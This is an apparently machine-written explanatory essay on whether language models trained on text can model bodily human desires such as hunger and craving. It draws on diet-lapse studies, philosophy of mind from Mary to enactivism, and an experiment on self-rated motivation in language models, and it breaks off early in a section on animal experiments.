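# Can a system trained on text model human desire without a body?

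## What the question asks

Language models are computer systems trained to predict text. Many human desires depend on the condition of the body. A hungry person wants food more than a full one does, and a tired person wants to rest. A language model has no stomach or muscles, and what it contains about hunger or tiredness comes from what people have recorded, mostly in writing. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much of human desire such a system can capture, and how much the lack of a body limits its predictions of what people will choose.

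Suppose a woman finishes lunch at two and resolves to eat nothing sweet until the next morning. At half past two, an app on her phone asks whether she has kept to her diet and why, and she types "I'm full from lunch". When it asks again at six, she has eaten a bar of chocolate and types "very hungry". I invented the woman, but took both answers from a study by van Alebeek, Schröder and colleagues (2026), *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*. The researchers prompted 199 dieters in Austria and Germany four times a day for one or two weeks and sorted 5,402 of their reasons for keeping or breaking a diet.

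A system trained only on text about hunger would very probably predict that a dieter's resolution was in danger at six o'clock. People write a great deal about diets that lasted until the afternoon, and a system can learn that pattern without a body. But accuracy alone would not show that it models desire. The dieters reported a lapse in 20.69% of their entries, so a system that always answered "she kept to it" would have been right about 79% of the time without modelling anything.

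Hunger does not explain every lapse either. Fewer than a quarter of the participants ever gave it as a reason. Just under half ever mentioned a craving, which the researchers counted separately as a felt desire rather than a physiological need. Some of this variation arose because some diaries were short. Among people who reported many lapses, around 80% named some physiological reason at least once. Still, van Alebeek and colleagues point out that an algorithm fitted to a group of dieters usually predicts the lapses of any one of them poorly.

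People also give these reasons after the event. *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment studies of appetite and affect* (Randle, Ahern and colleagues, 2023) covers ten studies of dieters, several of which took ratings beforehand, and the results conflict. In one study of 189 people, a rise in hunger predicted a lapse at the next prompt. In another, of 159 people, tiredness and cravings predicted a lapse, but hunger did not. So when a system trained on text receives the words "very hungry", typed after the chocolate, it receives evidence about the woman's body that is also her own explanation of what she did, which may be wrong.

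### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a very large collection of numbers with random values. Engineers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then looks at the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers slightly, to make that token more probable in similar contexts. In symbols, training reduces the sum over all positions *t* of

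−log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1)),

where w_t is the token at position *t* and the tokens before it are the context. Take the sentence "I skipped breakfast and by noon I was starving". A model that gave "starving" a probability of 40% incurs a penalty of about 0.9 (using natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 1% incurs a penalty of about 4.6. Nobody tells the model what starving is. But the penalty over trillions of tokens only comes down if the numbers come to reflect regularities in what people write, and the link between missed meals and wanting food is one of those regularities.

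Developers call this stage pretraining. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes a second stage, post-training, which turns the pretrained system into an assistant that behaves as the company intends. In one common method, people compare two answers, and developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely.

The leading models also learn from more than text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists over 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video, some of which went in as transcripts or captions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists text and images in the same top size bands, including data on people's preferences, but no audio or video. Both forms have a row for other kinds of data, which both companies marked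 as not applicable. Recordings of heart rate, blood sugar or stomach contractions would presumably go there. The training text must still include some such readings, in tables in medical papers, but only as written numbers about somebody's body.

A system trained only on text is therefore a limiting case, but it is still the right place to begin because it isolates what writing can supply. If text is enough to model some part of human desire, adding images is unlikely to change that. Where text falls short, images and human feedback might or might not fill the gap. A photograph of a runner bent double at the finish shows her posture but not the ache she feels. Human feedback comes from people with bodies, but it records which of two answers on a screen they prefer, usually without any information about their physical state, such as when they last ate.

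### Desire and the body

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) opens with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make some, feels an urge for it if she has to wait, finds the thought of it pleasant and keeps returning to that thought. Philosophers disagree about which of these is the desire and which merely accompany it. In *Desire* (2006), Schroeder finds three main answers among philosophers who treat desire as part of the natural world.

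The most widely held theory of desire, the action-based theory, says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Critics object that this counts too many dispositions as desires. For example, a nervous tennis player may believe that a certain serve will produce a double fault and serve that way because of the belief, without wanting to lose the point.

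On the pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. The philosopher Galen Strawson supports this theory by imagining creatures that can feel but have never been able to act, and that would still seem to want things. Opponents answer that a satisfied desire normally causes pleasure, so the pleasure cannot be the desire itself.

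According to Schroeder's learning-based theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process in which rewards shape later behaviour. A creature that could neither move nor feel might then have desires, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges most people will find outlandish.

A desire, defined loosely enough to cover all three, is a state that moves someone towards getting or doing something. Psychologists who study daily life tend to use a narrower definition. *The Qwantify app dataset* gives the typical one as a feeling of wanting, which at its most intense is a craving. A good forecast of actions captures a large part of desire if desire is a disposition to act, but only its effects if desire is a feeling. Animal experiments also show that wanting a reward and liking it can occur separately. Whether a language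 model has desires of its own is a different question, since a system could model other people's hunger without being hungry.

A bodily state is a temporary physical condition that affects motivation, such as hunger, sexual arousal, fatigue or pain. The brain registers these states through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition, including heartbeat, nausea and stomach fullness. The brain also regulates the organs it monitors, according to *The Coding Logic of Interoception*. *Can Interoception Improve the Pragmatic Search for Biomarkers in Psychiatry?* connects these signals with urges and drives and adds that the brain processes some of them without awareness. The woman with the chocolate cannot write about a signal that never reached her awareness, so a system trained on text cannot learn about it from her, although a physiologist can measure it with instruments and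 publish the result.

Affect is feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant and varies in intensity, and it includes both moods and emotions. The diet studies that Randle and colleagues reviewed measure it by asking people to rate how they feel, mostly on five-point scales.

Embodied cognition is a family of views on which thinking depends on having and using a body, not only on processing symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* distinguishes three claims within it. One is that the science of the mind should drop notions such as symbol and inference, and another is that the body is literally part of the thinking system. The third, called conceptualization, is that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. This claim has the most direct consequences for language models.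 If it is right, a system without a body either lacks the concept of hunger or attaches some other concept to the word.

### Three senses of modelling desire

People who disagree about whether a machine can model desire often mean different things by "model". Predictive modeling means forecasting what people will choose. Structural modeling means representing how desire changes with the state of the body, including in cases nobody has observed. Experiential modeling means knowing what it is like to have the desire.

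Suppose the woman breaks her diet between half past two and six on four weekdays out of five. A program that predicts a lapse every weekday afternoon will be right 80% of the time. That is a decent result in the predictive sense, though the program contains nothing about hunger. Now suppose her employer moves lunch to four o'clock. The program still predicts a lapse before six. A model in which appetite drops after a meal and then gradually rises would predict a lapse in the evening instead, even with no data on four o'clock lunches. That model succeeds in the structural sense, but it might be only twenty lines of code, and few people would say it knows what hunger feels like.

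Conversely, knowing what a desire is like does not guarantee a good forecast of it. The woman has known hunger all her life, but at two o'clock she still misjudged what she would want at six. Psychologists call this kind of error the hot-cold empathy gap, in which people in one bodily state mispredict what they or others will want in another.

Any model of this woman that a language model has is derived from descriptions and records, not from sharing her bodily make-up. A friend who guesses that she will be ravenous by six may also rely on records of her past behavior, but he can draw on his own experience of skipping a snack too. Much of the dispute is about how much that experience adds. It may add very little in familiar conditions, and someone who makes forecasts only in those conditions may never find out whether the model behind them captures the structure of her hunger or only its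 usual timing.

### The argument against a full model

The case for doubting language models here has four steps.

1. Bodily states strongly change what people want.
2. How they do so cannot be recovered from what people write.
3. A system without a body has no other access to it.
4. So such a system cannot model human desire fully.

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues defend a similar position in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). They write that the models "parse 'hunger' without ever knowing need" and that the resulting understanding is statistical. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interacting with the world as a robot does, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own internal state. They say AI research has worked almost entirely on the external kind. They also argue that signals from inside the body differ in nature from images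 or sound, because an organism has to keep the quantities these signals measure within narrow limits or die.

The main example Kadambi and colleagues give is a weakness in seeing movement. People immediately recognise a human figure in a point-light display, which is a handful of moving dots, but models of 2025 often failed to, especially when the figure was slightly rotated. They report that a newer model had already improved on this. Most of their evidence is not about desire, and they report no test of whether a model misjudges what a hungry person will do. They also think engineers could supply what models lack by giving them internal states to regulate, so their position is less final than step 4.

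Step 1 is a claim about people that experiments can test directly. Researchers leave volunteers hungry, tired, aroused or in mild pain and compare their choices with those of people in an ordinary state. Animal studies and formal models bear on how the effect arises. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, a diary study, gathered 41,461 reports from daily life. Of the temptations recorded, 43.3% concerned food, 11.4% sleep and 13.8% media. Wanting to look at a phone does not obviously depend on any bodily state, so even if all four steps hold, the gap may be wide for some desires and negligible for others.

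The argument depends mostly on step 2, which can be read in two ways. It could mean that no one ever writes the relation down, or that no one could work it out from everything people have written. The first claim can be true while the second is false. Probably no dieter has ever set out how her chance of a lapse rises with each hour after lunch, yet several thousand timed answers from many dieters might contain the curve. Some philosophers argue that descriptions cannot, in principle, convey such things. People who have never felt pain or hunger are a natural comparison, since they too must learn about it from others. Researchers can also test what models have learned about bodily experience. Studies in which people in one bodily state make predictions about another are also relevant. If people often predict wrongly, having a body is not sufficient, and their mistakes will also be in the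 text that models learn from.

Whether step 3 holds depends on what goes into training and what happens when engineers give a model bodily measurements or a simulated body. The step is easiest to defend for a system trained only on text. It needs a separate defence for a model trained on a billion photographs and the preferences of human raters, because those sources might contain information about the body that writing leaves out.

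Whether step 4 follows depends on the word "fully". If it includes the experiential sense, many people will accept the conclusion at once, but it will imply little about a model's forecasts. In the structural sense, the test is whether a model's predictions change correctly when a person's bodily state changes in a way that its training data did not cover. In the predictive sense, researchers can compare a model's forecasts with what people actually chose, and check whether the errors grow when those people were hungry, exhausted or in pain.

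## Philosophical arguments that desire cannot be learned from descriptions

Philosophers argued about what descriptions leave out long before language models existed. Some argue that no amount of reading can convey what a desire is like for the person who has it. Others argue that to want anything, a creature must be alive, or at least have a body with needs. Either conclusion could be true even if a language model correctly predicted what a dieter would do. So for each argument, it matters whether the conclusion limits what a model can predict or only means that the model does not experience desire.

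### A scientist who has never had a craving

Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen. When she leaves the room and sees colours, it seems obvious that she learns something. But she already had all the physical information, so Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts, and that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. He added that the same argument works for taste and bodily sensations.

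The Mary thought experiment is easy to adapt to cravings. Suppose a drip has fed Mary so steadily since birth that she has never been hungry or wanted any particular food. She has studied everything science could ever discover about appetite. One morning the drip fails, and by evening she craves bread.

1. Before the drip failed, Mary had all the physical information about craving.
2. When she first craved bread, she learned something about craving.
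3. So some information about craving is not physical.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, "physical" information here covers the biology, the causal links between brain processes, stimuli and behaviour, and even the results of psychological experiments, as long as they can be stated without mentioning feelings. A real language model has much less of this information than Mary, because the science of appetite is unfinished. But its training text includes many people's descriptions of their own cravings, which Mary's physical information leaves out.

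The premise that Mary had all the physical information assumes that a person could get it by reading. The philosopher Owen Flanagan doubts this. He separates the claim that everything is physical from the claim that scientific language can express everything physical, and thinks Mary's case may show that scientific language has limits without showing that anything non-physical exists. Torin Alter similarly argues that nobody has established that all physical facts can be learned from descriptions. This objection may rescue physicalism, but it counts against learning desire from text alone, since it implies that text leaves out part of craving. Daniel Stoljar objects instead that none of us has anything close to complete knowledge of appetite, so our sense that Mary would still be missing something may only reflect our own ignorance of the relevant facts.

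Daniel Dennett rejects the premise that Mary learns something. He thinks someone who knew all the physical facts would not be surprised by colour, and would spot the trick if shown a blue banana. In the craving version, Mary would notice the wrong signs if tricksters made her thirsty and told her it was hunger. Defenders reply that recognising a state when it arrives is different from having known it beforehand. Once Mary feels the craving, she forms a new concept of it and attaches her old knowledge to that concept, so her old knowledge was incomplete. The premise that Mary learns something is popular, though that does not show it is true. In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, reported in the Stanford entry, 82% of respondents answered that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red.

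Martine Nida-Rümelin complicated the argument with a character called Marianna, who leaves her black-and-white surroundings for a house full of abstract paintings and coloured chairs but cannot see the sky. She now knows what several colours look like, but not which of them other people see in a clear daytime sky, and she may guess wrong. Similarly, someone who felt her first pang with no context would not know whether other people call it hunger or nausea, or what they tend to do about it. She would have to learn that from what they say and do, much of which appears in the text that models learn from.

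### Lewis's reply

David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something when she leaves, but denied that this showed she had lacked any physical fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988), he argued that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. If so, the fact that Mary learned something does not imply that some information is not physical. On Lewis's view, she could have complete information about cravings and still be unable to imagine one, much as someone can know all about swimming and be unable to swim.

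Lewis compared her to a machine with two parts. One is a data bank, which stores what people tell it and answers questions. The other recognises patterns using templates, which it can make only from patterns someone shows it. There is no reason to expect such a machine to be able to build a template from a description in the data bank. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it has all the information but lacks an ability. Lewis was writing about people, but the data bank is a fair picture of how sceptics see language models.

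As the philosopher Schwarz points out, Lewis agreed that Mary gains abilities and also learns facts about her own present situation, such as that she is seeing colours now. Similarly, a forecaster who knows everything about craving in general still needs to know that this woman is craving something at this moment. A person usually knows that about herself without asking, but a language model has this information only if someone or something supplies it.

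Critics doubt that having these abilities is the same as knowing what an experience is like. Earl Conee describes Martha, who is very good at picturing a shade midway between two shades she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but she does not know what it looks like until she does so. Conee and Alter also describe a person who cannot imagine colours but surely knows what green looks like while she stares at something green. Similarly, a person in the middle of a craving seems to know what it is like, even if she will be unable to imagine it tomorrow. Brie Gertler adds that we can recognise an experience because we know what it is like, rather than the reverse.

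Most physicalists reply instead that Mary gains new knowledge of an old fact. Suppose a man who has lost his memory reads that John is in Amsterdam, without realising that he is John. When he finds out that he is John, he comes to know in a new way something he already knew. Jackson himself later retracted the argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*.

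### Whether Mary could have predicted the craving

The argument starts from the assumption that Mary can predict what hungry people do, so none of these disputes concerns that ability. Jackson also describes a man called Fred, who sees two different colours where everyone else sees one red. Jackson allows that investigators know everything about Fred's behaviour and his dispositions to behave, and lack only the knowledge of what the extra colour is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1958 example by Herbert Feigl, in which a Martian with no sense of humour and no feelings of piety watches people laugh at jokes and commemorate an armistice. Feigl assumes that the Martian can predict every response, including every word people say, but lacks the imagery and empathy that come from having had the feelings. On the same assumption, a Martian with no appetite could predict every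 time a person breaks a diet.

The thought experiment only assumes that the Martian can predict human behaviour, so it is no evidence that language models can. The Martian relies on a complete science of human behaviour, which no library contains. But because of that assumption, the Mary argument cannot support doubts about prediction. Anyone who thinks a system will misjudge hungry people because it has never been hungry needs another reason.

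An earlier version of Lewis's list, from 1983, included the ability to predict one's own behaviour "by imaginative experiments". A woman who knows what it is to crave bread can picture a warm loaf and notice what she is inclined to do. Mary cannot run that experiment, but she can reach the same forecast by calculation, so she loses no predictive ability if that method is equally good. A language model relies on whatever it has extracted from text, and experiments are needed to show whether that works as well. Psychologists have long disputed whether people predict each other by such imaginative experiments or by applying a theory, and people's errors about hunger and arousal are relevant to that dispute.

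### Valuing an experience in advance

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul applied the thought behind the Mary case to decisions. Her main example is having a first child. A couple think carefully about what parenthood would be like for them, compare it with staying childless, and choose. Paul argues that this procedure is not rational, though most people would recommend it. In *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, Cath (2018) reconstructs part of her argument as follows.

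1. Only someone who has had a child can know what parenthood is like.
2. You can work out roughly how good or bad it would be for you only if you know what it is like.
3. So you can work out roughly how good or bad it would be for you only if you have had a child.

Critics of the claim that only parents can know what parenthood is like point to people who have looked after younger siblings, babysat and talked at length with parents, and who seem to know something about it. Paul could answer that she means knowing it fully, from the inside. This makes the claim trivially true, but the argument needs the same meaning in the next premise, which then looks much weaker because a rough estimate does not seem to require full knowledge. Cath argues that each premise is plausible on some reading of "know what it is like", but that no single reading makes both plausible. He allows that Paul has possible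 responses, and that other examples of hers might survive the objection.

Addictive craving may be one desire that cannot be learned from descriptions. A person who has never smoked has wanted other things, but perhaps none of those desires resembles wanting a cigarette after twenty years of smoking. If so, she has little basis for estimating what that craving is like, and she may underestimate the risk of addiction when a friend offers her a first cigarette.

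Even then, Paul's conclusion concerns what a person who has to choose can work out by imagining her own future. It doesn't rule out other ways of forecasting. A researcher who has never smoked can use records of ten thousand new smokers to estimate how many will be smoking daily in two years. The researcher is better placed than the smoker to make this kind of forecast, and a language model trained on what former smokers have written may be too. Paul was aware that people could consult such records. She worried less about their accuracy than that a person who decided by them would be setting aside her own point of view on her life. But there are no records or testimony for a drug that nobody has taken, so a forecaster would have to reason from how it acts on the body.

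### What testimony can pass on

In the passages that Cath quotes, Lewis and Paul hold that no amount of telling can teach someone what a truly new experience is like. Faulkner (2021) notes in *Communicating your point of view* that philosophers have made similar claims about moral and aesthetic testimony. Yet people constantly write and read accounts of experiences the reader has not had. Karl Marlantes wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for politicians who might send others to fight. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans, and it would be odd to insist that she has learned nothing about what war is like.

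Cath resolves the conflict by distinguishing three grades of knowledge of an experience. Someone has gold knowledge of war if her idea of how war feels comes from attending to her own experience of it. She has silver knowledge if it comes from other experiences of hers that are similar in relevant ways. An ambulance officer, for instance, has dealt with badly injured and sometimes violent people, and after reading Marlantes she can pick out which parts of her own memories resemble his. Someone has bronze knowledge if she knows true things about how war feels but cannot connect them with any feelings of her own. Testimony can give people bronze knowledge directly and guide them towards silver, but it cannot give them gold.

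On this scheme, a language model has at most bronze knowledge of hunger, assuming that it has no feelings of its own to draw on. Cath's ranking concerns how someone grasps the truths, not only how many she has, and bronze knowledge varies a great deal in quantity. He compares two students of war, one who has studied only guilt and shame and another who has also studied comradeship and elation in combat. The second knows more about what war is like. She would presumably also be better at predicting which veterans will want to go back, although neither student has felt any of these emotions. A large amount of bronze knowledge could therefore be more useful for prediction than a small amount of gold knowledge. In *Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath (2024) adds that a person with silver knowledge can sometimes imagine an experience better than someone who has had it.

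There may be a limit to how far people can imagine a new experience by drawing on similar ones. Cath discusses the possibility that some experiences, such as seeing red, are "atomic", meaning that they have no parts or structure to share with other experiences. Nobody could get silver knowledge of those. It is unclear whether any atomic experiences exist, and craving does not seem to be one. A craving typically has an object, some imagery, restlessness, an intensity that rises and falls, and relief when it ends. People can describe most of these features, and their behaviour reflects them. If anything about craving is atomic, it is probably some raw quality left over when all of these features are taken away, and it is hard to see how a difference in that quality alone would change what anyone does.

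Pain is a better case for the pessimist. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott discusses Elaine Scarry's claim that physical pain actively destroys language and reduces people to cries. But he also describes the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which Ronald Melzack helped to develop and which asks patients to choose words for the quality of their pain as well as its strength. Words such as "flickering", "pulsing", "throbbing" and "beating" form a group that describes rhythmic pain, and certain groups of words reliably indicate the cause or nature of a patient's suffering. A reader can therefore learn some of the structure of pain from words without feeling it. How much of an experience people can put into words also varies between language communities. English speakers agree much less on names for smells than on names for things they see, whereas speakers of Jahai, the language of a hunter-gatherer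 community, name smells as consistently as sights. A gap in English text may therefore reflect English rather than a limit of language in general.

Trott draws a more general conclusion about tests. To examine a system that takes in and produces only text, a researcher has to ask the question in words and accept an answer in words. If that is possible, some arrangement of what can be learned from text could in principle produce the right answers, even if it is only an enormous list of questions and answers. So a written test can never show that a model is missing something truly inexpressible. This argument is about what is possible, and Trott notes that actual models may still fail. It is weakest where the structural sense of modelling desire matters most. A list of answers does not help when somebody asks about a combination of hunger, cold and sleeplessness that is not on the list. To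 answer correctly, a system needs some grasp of how the states interact.

### Why wanting might need a living body

Under the arguments so far, a system could know a lot about desire without feeling it. A second group of philosophers makes a more basic objection, that a language model is not the kind of thing that can want anything.

1. To want something is for it to matter to whoever wants it.
2. Things matter only to a creature with a living body, whose needs it has to meet.
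3. A language model has no such body.
4. So a language model wants nothing.

To turn this into a claim about modelling, the argument needs one more premise, that only something which wants can model what others want.

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Maurice Merleau-Ponty discusses sexual desire through the case of Schneider, a German soldier wounded in the back of the head by shell splinters in the First World War. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein and the psychologist Adhémar Gelb studied him for years. Schneider no longer initiated sex, and erotic pictures, talk about sex and the sight of another person's body did not arouse him. Close contact produced some local response, but if his partner broke off, he did not try to continue. Merleau-Ponty thought that desire could not be just a reflex, since Schneider's reflexes still worked, and that Schneider had not simply lost some ideas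 about sex, since he could follow a conversation about it. In Merleau-Ponty's view, he had lost a way of perceiving in which a person's body finds another body attractive before any thought about it. If that is right, true beliefs about what people find attractive are no substitute for desire.

Later neurologists questioned several of Gelb and Goldstein's findings, and some suspected that Schneider had learned to perform for his examiners, so the case is less reliable than its fame suggests. Schneider had a living body and still lacked the desire, which shows that a body is not sufficient for desire, but the argument needs to show that one is necessary. Nobody seems to have tested whether he could predict what other men would find arousing, which is the ability that most resembles what a language model does.

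In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus drew on Merleau-Ponty to criticize the artificial intelligence of the time, which worked by explicit rules. He argued that a skilled driver or carpenter responds to what the situation calls for rather than consulting rules, and that what it calls for depends on the person's body and needs. He also argued that needs are often vague until something satisfies them. A man who falls in love, for example, did not previously need that particular woman. Once he has met her, the need becomes a need for her, and he sees his earlier restlessness in that light. A programmer could not have specified this goal in advance because it did not yet exist in that form.

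Language models escape part of this argument because nobody writes their rules. They learn from examples, including many love stories, and pick up many regularities that no one has ever stated. Dreyfus anticipated this reply in the introduction to the 1992 edition, where he argued that a network that learns from examples will generalise as people do only if it shares their needs, desires and emotions and has a similar body. This is one of the few claims in this tradition that directly predict errors. If Dreyfus is right, a model should do well on situations like those in its training text and make mistakes that no person would make in new ones.

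Two cognitive scientists reported roughly this kind of result in The Conversation, soon after GPT-4 came out. They had asked the earlier GPT-3 whether a paper map or a stone would be better for fanning coals, and it chose the stone. To cover one's hair for work in a fast-food restaurant, it chose a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper. They argued that people know such things because they have hands and hair and need to keep a job, and that no language model will understand language as people do without a humanlike body, senses and purposes. They also reported that GPT-4 answered the same questions correctly, though it still made mistakes with stranger objects. That pattern fits Dreyfus's prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the early models were not very good. We can infer little about current models from ones that old, and none of the questions was about what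 a person wants.

### Staying alive

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity of living organisms, have the most developed argument that only living things care about anything. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson use the example of bacteria swimming towards sugar. They argue that sugar is food because the bacteria have to keep rebuilding themselves and can use it to do so, not because of anything in its chemistry. Ezequiel Di Paolo adds that merely staying alive gives an organism only two conditions, alive and dead. For things to go better or worse for it, the organism must also monitor its own state and act before it reaches the point of death. On this view, hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat.

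In *Growing An Embodied Generative Cognitive Agent*, Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus (2023) assume a very strong version of this view for the sake of argument, in which every human goal is a refinement of one basic goal, keeping the body within working limits. Even mathematics and trade would then start from some disturbance of the body and end with its recovery. Changing a light bulb, for example, includes raising one's blood pressure enough to climb the stepstool. The three, who work for a company that develops AI, conclude that language models could be part of a system with goals of this kind, but not a replacement for it.

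This is too strong as a theory of what people want. People go on hunger strike, smoke, and use contraception. The woman who ate chocolate at six was not in any danger. Enactivists can reply that people also maintain habits and social identities, and that a hunger striker is sustaining her identity as a member of a movement. But if maintaining an identity is enough for things to matter, it is much less clear why the system has to be biologically alive. With Lynn and colleagues' version, one can always find some bodily disturbance behind a choice, but this rarely helps predict what a person will choose.

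Functionalists deny that a system must be alive to have desires. They define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn. Hunger is whatever state arises when a creature runs short of energy, makes food more attractive, and goes away after eating. Something made of silicon could be hungry if it had a state with that role. Functionalism does not imply that language models are hungry, since a lack of fuel produces no such state in them. Engineers might build one in, which would challenge the premise that such systems have no needs. If hunger is a pattern of causes and effects, someone can in principle write the pattern down, and a system that represented it would have a structural model of hunger even if it never felt hungry. Critics answer that the pattern leaves out how hunger feels, which is the same objection that the Mary thought experiment raises.

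In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. He traces experiences of emotion and mood to the brain's regulation of the body's interior. He presents this view as a serious possibility, not a proof. His argument concerns whether an AI system would feel anything. Even if he is right, a language model that feels nothing could still forecast people's choices well.

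### Modelling a desire without having one

John Haugeland tried to connect feeling with understanding. His article *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) ends with the complaint that computers "don't give a damn". To follow an ordinary story, he argued, readers have to grasp why someone would be ashamed of a remark or risk a friendship over it, and only a being with its own life and self-respect at stake can do that. His argument supports the premise that a system has to want things in order to model wanting.

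The standard reply uses an example from John Searle, a critic of artificial intelligence. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle compared a computer simulation of understanding to a simulation of a rainstorm, which leaves nobody drenched, to argue that modelling a mind does not produce one. The same example also shows that a model can predict something without reproducing it, since weather models often forecast rain very well. If a language model of hunger is like a model of a storm, then the fact that it is not hungry is no objection to its predictions about hunger.

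The comparison has a weakness that favours Haugeland. Meteorologists know the physics of air and water, and thousands of instruments measure current conditions. No one has equations of comparable quality for appetite, and a language model usually has no instruments measuring anyone's bodily state. People can compensate by consulting their own reactions, which a system without reactions cannot do. So the storm example refutes the idea that one must have a desire to model it, but it does not show whether a model trained on text has a good enough substitute for the equations and the instruments.

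Another argument for Haugeland's side draws on brain scans. When people read "kick", areas that control the leg become more active, and many researchers have concluded that understanding an action word consists partly in rehearsing the action. If the same held for "starving", a system with no hunger to rehearse could not fully understand the word. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza challenged this inference in a 2008 review. Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell, but the saliva did not help them to recognise the bell. Similarly, a reader may grasp "kick" through an abstract representation, from which activity then spreads to the motor areas, and the scans would look the same. Mahon and Caramazza also cited patients with brain damage who can no longer use a tool but can still name it and say what it is for. They still gave the body a role, suggesting that sensory and motor information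 enriches an abstract concept when someone applies it. In Trott's view, there is good evidence that people run bodily simulations as they read, but the evidence that comprehension depends on them is more muddled. A similar question arises about Antonio Damasio's proposal that bodily signals guide decisions, and studying people who lack those signals can help to settle it.

If a language model trained only on text handles a task well, the task does not require bodily simulation. As Trott notes, this would not show that people do the task without simulation, since there may be several ways to get the same answers.

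### Do language models behave as if they want things?

The remaining claim is that a language model wants nothing. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) ran a rough experimental test of this claim. They left consciousness aside and asked whether models behave as motivated people do. They gave five models 1,305 small tasks in 15 categories, from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral, all already well behind the leading ones by 2026.

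Each model first rated how motivated it was to do a task, on a scale up to 100. In separate sessions, it carried out the task, chose between two tasks, or rated a task after reading a short prefix intended to raise or lower motivation. One prefix promised a $1,000 reward. Another said the task was probably too difficult and trying hard was pointless.

When the researchers asked for the ratings twice, the two sets correlated at 0.88 on average. The category of task accounted for about two-thirds of the variation, with coding tasks rated high and repetitive tasks low. When a model chose the same task from a pair both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. Higher ratings were moderately correlated with better overall performance (0.33 to 0.41). Another language model graded the work, which Nahum and colleagues acknowledge may have added noise.

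The prefixes moved the ratings in the expected directions. Discouraging prefixes also reduced effort and performance across the models. Encouraging prefixes had mixed effects on the work, so a model that rated itself more motivated did not reliably do better. In four of the five models, a threatened loss of money had stronger effects than a promised gain, which resembles a well-known pattern in people.

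Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, but they explicitly do not claim that motivation exists inside them. How much the result supports the idea that models have desires depends on the theory of desire. A stable tendency to choose coding over counting is at least the beginning of a desire if desire is a disposition to act, but the study provides no evidence either way if desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. The models also gave up nothing to get the tasks they preferred, because the researchers told them to pick a task and do it but stopped them before they began.

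The $1,000 offer raised the model's ratings and made it more likely to choose the task, even though a language model cannot spend money. The simplest explanation is that people become keener when promised money and write about it, and models reproduce the pattern. Nahum and colleagues similarly hypothesize that models may learn the human side of motivation from ordinary text, and that later training shapes what the models report about themselves as AI systems.

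If so, the experiment is better evidence that models represent human wants than that they have wants of their own. In a second part of the study, the researchers asked 162 people in Britain and the United States to rate how motivated either a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. People's expectations of humans and of AI were not significantly related. For example, people expected humans to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be, and the models' ratings of their own motivation for this task were high.

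A correlation of 0.47 means that the human ratings account for a little over a fifth of the variation in the models' answers. The researchers also picked the 60 tasks to cover the full range of the models' ratings evenly, which may have raised the correlation above what an ordinary mix of tasks would give. The human ratings measured what people believe motivates others, so if most people underestimate how much fatigue changes what they want, a model could match the ratings perfectly and reproduce the mistake. Nahum and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate a task as it would seem after a night without sleep or a day without food, so their results do not show whether the models can predict how motivation changes with the state of the body.

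## Models and animal experiments on how the body sets what is wanted

Researchers can change the state of an animal's body directly and watch what the animal then approaches or avoids. Animals also give no explanations of their behaviour that could mislead researchers. Neuroscientists have used such experiments to build equations in which the value of a reward depends on a bodily variable. The results support the claim that bodily states strongly change what an animal wants. But the equations also describe this relation in writing, which makes it harder to argue that it can't be learned from text.

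### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", or incentive salience, which is the pull towards a reward, from "liking", which is the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, as when a hungry person is drawn to bread and then enjoys it. This sense of wanting is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes considered judgements about what would be good to have. A smoker who has decided to quit may still feel a strong pull when someone nearby lights a cigarette.

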